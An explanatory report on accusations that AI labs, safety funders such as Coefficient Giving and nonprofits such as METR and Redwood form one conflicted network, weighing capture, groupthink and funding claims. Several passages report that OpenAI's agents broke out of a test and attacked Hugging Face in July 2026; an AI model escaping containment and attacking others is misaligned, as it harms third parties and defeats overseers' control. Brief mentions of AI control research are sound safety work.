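# The charge that AI safety is one interlocking network of labs, funders and nonprofits

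## The organisations, the money and the terms of the dispute

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, either through misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, or through people losing control of the systems they build. Much of the field grew out of effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic and social movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar. Critics charge that the leading AI companies, the foundations that pay for safety work and the nonprofits that study, test and lobby on AI form one network, and that governments and the public should distrust its advice. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Donald Trump, calls it the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a related complaint from the left, that the movement's money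 increasingly goes to other effective altruists. People in the movement reply that outsiders mistake a loose collection of people for a bloc. Shanil Wijesinghe, a nonprofit worker in the movement, calls EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement" in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

### Labs, funders, nonprofits and advocates

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The best known are Google DeepMind, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Anthropic is at the centre of the dispute because so many of its employees come from the same circles as the safety nonprofits. Early in 2026, nearly 30 of them registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic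 employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 after selling a record $81.3 billion of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven founders together own about a tenth of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to the Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so they may soon be among the largest donors to the field that scrutinises their own company.

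For now the largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures remains a separate foundation and the main source of the money. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through it, though it has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving finds and vets grants. Its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history it operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

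Coefficient Giving has turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time it was renamed. AI is one of more than a dozen causes on its list, alongside lead poisoning, farm animal welfare and global health. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI across effective altruism as a whole.

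Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives on a smaller scale through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks a panel of outsiders, called recommenders, to evaluate applicants and suggest how Tallinn should divide his money. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders and an expected total of $34.92 million, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Three of the recommenders chose to stay anonymous, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund estimates a total of $20 million to $40 million for 2026. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds. It is a separate organisation, but Coefficient Giving supplied some of its early operating money.

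The research and evaluation nonprofits spend much of this money. The most important to the dispute is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It studies advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR is an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims, and it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. Redwood Research, which often appears alongside METR in the dispute, works on "AI control", methods for preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it has aims its developers never intended. Epoch AI collects data on the field's progress, such as the computing power used to build new models and their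 scores on standard tests. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers.

The last group works on policy, advocacy and journalism. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks. Encode campaigns for AI legislation. In July 2026 it gave organisational support to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of American frontier labs asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation by a student newspaper, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among Encode's backers. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds reporting on AI and publishes Transformer. Transformer, which has published some of the most detailed reporting on the network's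 money, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and that Longview has donated to Tarbell.

### How they grew up together

Effective altruism took shape around 2011, the year Moskovitz and Tuna launched Good Ventures. The movement's early members, including the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, asked which charities saved the most lives for a given sum. Some came to think that preventing a future catastrophe could do more good than almost anything else, and they ranked advanced AI high among the possible causes. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety work in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and Coefficient Giving now says it "jumpstarted the field". Few other donors were interested then, so a small group of donors and researchers got to know each other early.

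In the winter of 2020–21 a group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they worried that OpenAI was not on course to develop AI safely. They quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build their own models. From then on, people with mutual friends and a shared worry about AI worked both in the nonprofits and at the top of a company competing to build it.

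In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of effective altruism, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Nonprofits that had counted on grants from his Future Fund lost them, and some faced demands to return money already paid. Effective altruism had grown steadily until then and, by AFP's account, suffered badly for several years. The collapse also removed a large second source of money for AI safety, which strengthened Open Philanthropy's position. About a year later, METR separated from the Alignment Research Center, an older safety research group, and became an independent nonprofit.

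Open Philanthropy changed its name on 18 November 2025, the same month that Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". It attributed the change to its growing work with other donors. By then the network's critics had the attention of the White House, and over the following year the network's members gained a more formal role in overseeing the labs. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in August.

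In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier lab give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to its work, and he named METR as an example. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) also reported concern among experts that the labs choose who reviews them. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a future law.

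These steps make the dispute more important. A friendship between a lab researcher and a nonprofit researcher mattered little to the public when both were writing papers, but it matters more once the nonprofit researcher has a desk at the lab and may one day inspect it under a statute.

### Five terms

An interlock is a tie between two organisations through a shared director, trustee, officer, funder or investor. The tie alone does not show how anyone behaves. The AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023, is a simple example of an interlock. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as funders, alongside several philanthropists, including Tallinn. A researcher with a grant from the fund therefore has a financial tie to four competing companies and to one of the safety field's main private donors.

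A conflict of interest exists when a private interest or close relationship could sway a professional judgement. An honest person can have one and still judge well, so the usual remedies (disclosure, stepping aside, selling the shares) do not require proof of misconduct. AI developers and evaluators both accept the idea. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, an evaluator, commits to reducing its conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

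Financial ties are easier to police than social ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might review the company.

Capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation or oversight away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. A rule that helps a lab is therefore not capture if the lab did nothing to bring it about, or if the rule serves the public as well as any alternative would. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for AI regulation has led to accusations of capture against the company.

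Groupthink occurs when a cohesive group loses critical judgement because its members seek agreement. It can happen without financial influence or bad faith. Agreement alone is weak evidence of groupthink, since people also agree when the evidence supports one conclusion.

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and policy aims, and whose advice governments use. Defenders of the AI safety field would be content with that description. But from outside, an epistemic community looks much like a group caught in groupthink, because in both, people know each other, read the same papers and reach similar conclusions. The two differ in how their members handle evidence and dissent, which a chart of who knows whom cannot show.

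### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the argument about the network runs together three claims:

- Ties of money, employment, family and friendship connect the labs, the funders and the nonprofits.
- Those ties change what people in the network judge to be true or wise.
- The changed judgements serve the labs.

Sacks's argument moves quickly from the existence of ties to their effects. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money, over $1 billion, to a small circle of donors. Grant records can confirm or correct this claim about ties. Sacks then argued that the money had bought a publicity campaign and turned Americans against AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in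 the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The poll cannot support that conclusion, because the two countries differ in many ways besides the presence of EA donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg another reason for doubt: most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about. He added that if some wealthy people believe a risk is serious, that is no reason to think it isn't. His point is a reason not to dismiss the risk because of who pays to study it, but it does not show that the payments have no influence.

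The Stanford Review makes a similar leap when it traces the past employers, political donations and funders of the people behind the July open letter, and presents the findings as part of the evidence for a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists. A shared employer or donor shows that people are connected, but proving premeditation would take other evidence, such as plans, instructions or an agreed division of labour.

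Critics who point to the same donors disagree about whom the network serves. Sacks complains that it pushes for tougher regulation of AI companies. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Both could be partly right if tougher rules would hurt some labs and help Anthropic, but anyone making that case has to identify specific rules and show their effects.

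Each claim can also be true without the next. A nonprofit may get most of its budget from Coefficient Giving and still publish exactly what it would have published with any other funder's money. A close circle of friends may talk each other into an exaggerated fear of AI and then support policies that do the labs serious harm. A lab may even profit from expert advice that no tie has influenced, for instance if an economist with no link to the field favours safety tests that only large companies can afford.

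The three claims need different evidence. Company filings, grant databases and disclosures can establish ties. Influence on judgement is harder to show. It requires checking whether people with a tie assess the same question differently from people without one, or whether grantees ever criticise their funders and suffer for it. Finding out whether the labs benefit requires following particular laws and decisions to see who lobbied for them, what changed and who gained. The sections below present the cases for and against the network, then take the three claims in that order.

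## The charge that the network exists to win favourable regulation

According to the argument that the safety network serves the labs, a few donors fund many groups, which spread alarm about AI. The alarm leads to new rules, which large labs can afford to follow and small rivals cannot. This makes the large labs more valuable, and because some of the donors hold their shares, the donors then have more to give to the groups. Kevin Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, described most of this loop in a post on X on 14 September 2026. David Sacks and Nirit Weiss-Blatt had already argued for parts of it.

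The argument is strongest when it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Bass blames "structural financial incentives", which could have this effect without a plan. A donor who fears AI tends to fund people with the same fear, while a researcher who thinks the danger is small has to find money elsewhere. Everyone involved could be sincere, and the result could still resemble a lobbying campaign for the largest labs. The Stanford Review makes a more serious accusation, that people in the network planned events together, which requires evidence of planning.

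### Donors and alarm

Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, provides the evidence for the first step. According to Roytburg, the small group of donors on Weiss-Blatt's map includes Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt says Open Philanthropy is "by far" the largest donor and calls the resulting movement top-down.

Her figure of over $1 billion includes $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Weiss-Blatt explained in a post on X that two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, had left this money out, and that including it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The title of one article on her publication list describes the $665 million as a cryptocurrency donation to the institute. One gift to one organisation therefore makes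 up roughly half of either total. That is still a striking concentration of wealth, but weaker evidence that a few donors pay for hundreds of groups.

Open Philanthropy told Fortune that much of its work aims to advance science and technology, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of AI's risks. This answers the complaint that Open Philanthropy is hostile to technology, but not the one that a single funder has so much influence over a field.

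Some of the groups do buy publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The newspaper described such videos as a change of strategy, after a decade in which it said wealthy tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

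That history fits poorly with Sacks's claim in November 2025 that donors' money had turned the American public against AI, since much of the money had gone to persuading officials and academics. Bass unintentionally weakens the claim further when he says China is optimistic about AI because it "is keeping messaging tight". If he is right, the gap between Chinese and American polls could reflect control of opinion in China, so it is weak evidence of propaganda in America.

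### Rules that favour large labs

Sacks made the best-known version of the charge on 14 October 2025. Replying to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. Clark's post was an essay about his fears of AI, first given as a speech at a safety conference in Berkeley.

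The background was SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to report on safety and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse it. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic had backed a state law because Congress had made no progress on a national one. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

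In March 2026 Sacks restated the argument in a way that is harder to answer. He said on the All-In podcast that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or sell AI chips at home or abroad. According to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, he allowed that the motive might be ideological but still considered the policy "a form of regulatory capture" because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

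Sacks is right that motive does not settle whether this is regulatory capture, because a company can steer regulation away from the public interest while believing its own warnings. But showing that a rule benefits large companies is not enough to prove capture. Aircraft certification is costly for small manufacturers, and few people would call it capture for that reason alone.

The two policies would also probably affect competition differently. A licence for each new model would impose a delay and a fixed legal cost, which would burden a start-up more than a company with billions in revenue. SB 53 places its reporting duties on large companies, including Anthropic. It could still hurt start-ups indirectly, for example if many states passed conflicting laws, but its text is a poor example of a big company burdening small ones.

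Anthropic's relations with the federal government also count against the charge. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, remarked that a sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group and one of Anthropic's fiercest opponents, recounts that Trump barred the company from all federal agencies and that his Secretary of War declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic then sued. These events make it hard to argue that Anthropic has captured the government in Washington, though they do not rule out that it tried.

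### The return of the money

Bass argues that the chain is circular. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds Anthropic shares, which Bass valued at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He says the foundation pays for most of the network, including METR and the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI. As Anthropic grows, he argues, its friends can afford more warnings about AI and more evaluators to address the danger: "They are selling the problem, and then selling the solution to the problem". He concludes that all these organisations depend on Anthropic's survival, and he has called for a congressional investigation.

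Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had nearly 5 million views and said Protos had not checked its claims. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". His reply addresses personal greed, but Bass's argument does not depend on it, because a foundation whose assets grow can make larger grants even if its founder gains nothing.

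The weaker step in the circle is the claim that alarm raises Anthropic's value. If it does not, Anthropic's success pays for more safety work, but that work does nothing for Anthropic and the process does not feed itself. Reporters asked financial analysts a similar question in September 2026, when Anthropic employees were airing fears of extinction and investors expected the company to go public soon. Asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma of S&P said "No". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue, given how fast the companies had grown. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) added that talk of dangerously powerful models counted, if anything, in the labs' favour. This gives Bass a little support, because frightening talk did not scare investors away and may have made the product look better, but the analysts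 attributed the valuation to sales.

Bass's claim that the network's money will grow with the labs is better supported. Pirate Wires (2026), a publication hostile to effective altruism, estimated that share sales by the big AI companies could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion figure combines $5.9 billion that donors have already spent with $37.8 billion that they have promised, so donors have yet to give away more than 85% of the total. The spent portion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, a figure the group does not limit to AI.

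The Bull Moose Project also names a different beneficiary, portraying AI safety as a cover for left-of-centre politics. It says that 99.8% of the donors' $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. It calls for a federal law overriding state AI rules and for scrutiny of the fellowships that place staff in government. Party donations can show where the donors' sympathies lie, but not whether a particular AI law helps Anthropic or harms its competitors.

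### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out whether competitors were secretly backing the safety nonprofits that opposed its conversion into a for-profit company. It suspected Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, or Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, now runs a rival lab and had sued to stop the conversion. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the nonprofits' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Like Sacks, OpenAI suspected that competitors were funding safety groups, though it suspected different competitors than he did.

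At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said this raised fair questions about Encode's funding. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, objected that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates had filed nothing in the case.

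The demands went well beyond Musk. *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the nine requests to Encode. OpenAI asked for every funding source, with amounts and dates, and for all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI. Encode was campaigning for the bill at the time. Kwon defended the word "all" as standard opening language that lawyers on each side then negotiate down. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see the relevance to the lawsuit.

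The groups denied the connection. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, pointed out that his organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity also denied the connection, according to Tech Report, and said its funders included relatives of the late Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower.

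One of OpenAI's clues was that the Coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company explained that the name came from their street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

Kwon later reported that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, that discovery (the stage of a lawsuit when the parties demand evidence) had closed, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. He did not report any payment from Musk. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that in August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI and any part Meta had played in it.

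OpenAI also complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission that the Coalition had broken state lobbying law and concealed ties to Musk, according to NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. The accusation is not evidence of such ties without documents to support it.

Because the groups withheld material, OpenAI's failure to find anything does not prove that there was nothing to find. Still, OpenAI had subpoenas, expensive lawyers and a strong reason to publicise a cheque from Musk. Johnston said that insurers afterwards refused to cover the Midas Project, in at least one case explicitly because of the dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* recounted that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised his employer in public, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole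 career".

### The Stanford Review's chain of associations

The Stanford Review, which had only public evidence to work from, starts its account on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. Two days later, two members of Congress who had received donations from Anthropic introduced AI bills. The employees' open letter followed on 28 July and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research on 26 August. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned about two weeks later, and on 12 September Amodei called for the labs to slow down together. The Review attributes the sequence to effective altruists who used each event to build support for a slowdown.

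Most of its evidence is links between people, which vary widely in strength. Funding links are the strongest. The Review reports that Encode, which helped organise the letter, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and that those two funders and Coefficient Giving all fund Redwood. Such grants help explain how small organisations could respond so quickly, but they do not show whether a donor asked for the response.

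The Review gets at least one detail wrong when it says that Jaan Tallinn founded and currently leads both the fund and the institute. Field reported in October 2025 that Max Tegmark was the institute's president and Anthony Aguirre a co-founder and its executive director. Tallinn may have considerable influence as a donor, but the institute is not simply his organisation.

The employment links are mostly past jobs. Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead Guidelight AI Standards, the other group behind the letter. Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and the Review notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley took the job, so the money has no bearing on him. Of the three investigators the Review names, Ajeya Cotra used to work at Coefficient Giving, Ryan Greenblatt with the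 effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and Hjalmar Wijk at two research groups with roots in the movement. The three therefore probably knew the campaigners' arguments well, and perhaps the campaigners too.

Adler's link to effective altruism is more doubtful. He once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes scientific and technological progress, and the Review calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist". The Review gives no evidence for that description, which remains unverified. Without it, this job does not connect Adler to the movement.

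Shared donations are even weaker evidence. In April 2026 Adler gave to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its money from Public First, an advocacy group that Anthropic largely funds. Adler and Anthropic therefore funded the same cause, but no money passed from Anthropic to Adler, and he donated three months before the incident he supposedly helped to exploit.

The Review lists when several people joined the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site, including Beth Barnes of METR and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood in 2014 and Hedley in 2015. An account is reasonable evidence that someone has taken an interest in effective altruism. But people who have discussed the dangers of AI for over a decade would be expected to speak up when AI agents attack a company, whether or not anyone told them to. The Review also mentions a marriage, old housemates and a past romance. These are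 further evidence of a small social circle, but they don't connect anyone to a plan.

Coxon's resignation is the only real sign of coordination. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the announcement within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of AI catastrophe. Coxon had clearly arranged the interview in advance, and some of those who reposted him probably knew the announcement was coming. But people who leave a company in protest often plan their publicity, and the arrangement could have involved very few people. It is not evidence of who organised the July letter or why METR investigated the attack.

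Coxon is also an unlikely agent for Anthropic, because his announcement accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in the days that followed, as millions of people learned that AI researchers calculate the odds of human extinction. Bass treats Coxon as a product of Anthropic's feedback loop, but that would mean the loop produced an attack on Anthropic when investors expected the company to go public soon.

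A simpler explanation fits most of the Review's timeline. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, OpenAI disclosed it, and people who had long worried about such an event responded by drafting bills, signing letters, investigating or resigning. Events would have followed the same order whether these people were reacting separately or carrying out a shared plan. Distinguishing the two would require messages between the campaigners and the investigators from before 21 July, grant agreements that paid for the campaign, or evidence that METR shared its findings with the letter's organisers while still writing them. It would also help to know who introduced Coxon to the Wall Street Journal.

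The end of the story gives critics a better argument than the forum accounts do. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run three of Anthropic's rivals, endorsed Amodei's proposal within hours. An agreement among the leading companies to limit the pace of development could protect all of them from newcomers, even if their leaders knew nothing about effective altruist philosophy. This argument is close to Sacks's complaint about moats, and it depends on the terms of the agreement rather than on personal ties.

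### The critics' own interests

Several of the people who make the capture charge have money or power at stake. Sacks, who says regulation will crush start-ups, is a venture capitalist. Gizmodo (2025), summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that he held more than 430 investments in crypto and AI companies while advising Trump on both industries. Sacks disputed the reporting. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, Musk and Meta, and wanted to complete the restructuring that the nonprofits were trying to stop. Tech investors and AI firms had given over $100 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes new AI regulation and warns of a "vast force" trying to slow AI down.

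These interests are good reasons to check the critics' claims, and checking did turn up mistakes in the Stanford Review's account. But a critic's interests don't justify rejecting claims that hold up when checked. A grant from Moskovitz's foundation is the same size whether a neutral scholar or a rival investor points it out, and a licensing rule would burden start-ups whoever objected to it. Defenders of the safety groups have a particular reason to accept this, since they ask the public to judge METR's findings by the evidence, not by who its donors are.

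Not all the critics have such a stake. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, also thinks that talk of existential risk serves the industry. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 to head off regulation by asking for more research. He argues that the AI companies avoid regulation by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. Sacks, by contrast, thinks that alarm brings too much regulation. The record of any particular law could support one of these views or neither, but hardly both.

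## Critics in universities and inside the safety movement

Two other groups criticise the network without assuming that anyone in it wants to make money. Social scientists and AI ethics researchers say that AI safety is a closed intellectual culture that has persuaded itself, and then governments, that a speculative catastrophe is the main problem with AI. Some people who do fear a catastrophe say that the safety movement has come to depend on Anthropic and no longer judges the company properly. Unlike the capture charge, neither criticism requires a lab to be steering policy to its own advantage. A closed culture could mislead governments without helping any lab, and a movement could judge Anthropic too leniently out of friendship or hope.

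### A closed intellectual culture

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety community's epistemic culture, the habits by which it produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They studied how the community develops and sustains itself by examining web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

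One paper concluded that people drawn to effective altruism, the study of existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) have merged into one epistemic community, whose social life and research reinforce each other. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI risk and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted by other members. The community has supplied the student's books, friends, career advice and research literature. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can spread its ideas.

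Reputation can also shape what a forum's members believe. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much writing on AI risk appears, explains that moderators review every newcomer's first contribution by hand. Readers vote posts up or down, and the votes of well-regarded members count for more. This keeps out low-quality posts, but a newcomer with an unpopular view needs the approval of people who gained their standing by writing things the forum liked. Academic journals have a similar problem, since established scholars usually decide what to publish.

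In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast discussion, Ahmed explained why she began the study. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's money was pouring into a community she had known as a graduate student at Berkeley, and she wanted to see what the community would do with it. She noticed that the Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching, and that the professors thought of the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. A professor who never learned the funder's philosophy had probably not adopted it, but the money could still determine which questions the professor worked on that semester.

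Ahmed also complained of secrecy. When an audience member at Princeton asked whether the field disclosed its funding, as researchers who take tobacco money are expected to, she said she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to play down links to effective altruism. She did not estimate how common such advice was. At least some of the network is now more open; Transformer, for example, discloses its own funding.

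The study describes how the community's beliefs spread, which doesn't settle whether they are true. Other disciplines also have training schemes, prizes and favourite books, and a student can follow the path in Ahmed's example to a correct conclusion. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study to support the larger claim that this culture drives much of today's AI research and policymaking. Showing that would require evidence about particular decisions.

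When someone posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew only three comments. One reader found the text hard to read and could not find the main takeaway, the person who had posted it explained that it was not their paper, and the third comment was about formatting. These comments are too few to prove that the field ignores outsiders, though the limited response is consistent with criticism of its insularity.

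A better test of a closed culture is whether outsiders check its results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University reviewed ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in keeping with human values. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim, though nine included a substantial discussion of their limitations or remaining risks. The sample is tiny, and Navaie classified all the papers himself. He also had no matching sample of ordinary machine-learning papers, so alignment research may be no worse than other machine-learning research. He plans to follow this pilot with a study of at least thirty papers and a second coder.

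The charge also appears in publications inside the network. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Readers who commented were divided. One agreed, and added that researchers who mostly talk to each other never learn to explain their work to the public. Others objected that most participants in the MATS training programme publish at the main machine-learning conferences, and that the *AI 2027* team, which wrote a scenario of rapid and dangerous progress, works with the *AI as Normal Technology* team, which expects slower change.

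A milder version of the academic critics' complaint can be made against them. Ahmed's paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. One of the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, defended the arrangement, saying that earlier reviewers had told several contributors not to name power or had found them too negative about the computing community, so the editors wanted a more supportive process. The people who founded AI safety's forums and institutes could give much the same reason for doing so.

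### The ideologies behind general AI

In another paper in the special issue, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. AGI usually means a system that can match or surpass people across most intellectual tasks. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

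TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their followers tend to hope that technology will let people live far longer, enhance their minds and settle space. Gebru and Torres trace these hopes to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that they distinguish two waves of eugenics and place the seven ideologies in the second. According to TIME, they also argue that these beliefs lead followers to tolerate almost any means, including severe inequality and poverty, that makes a good outcome from AI slightly more likely.

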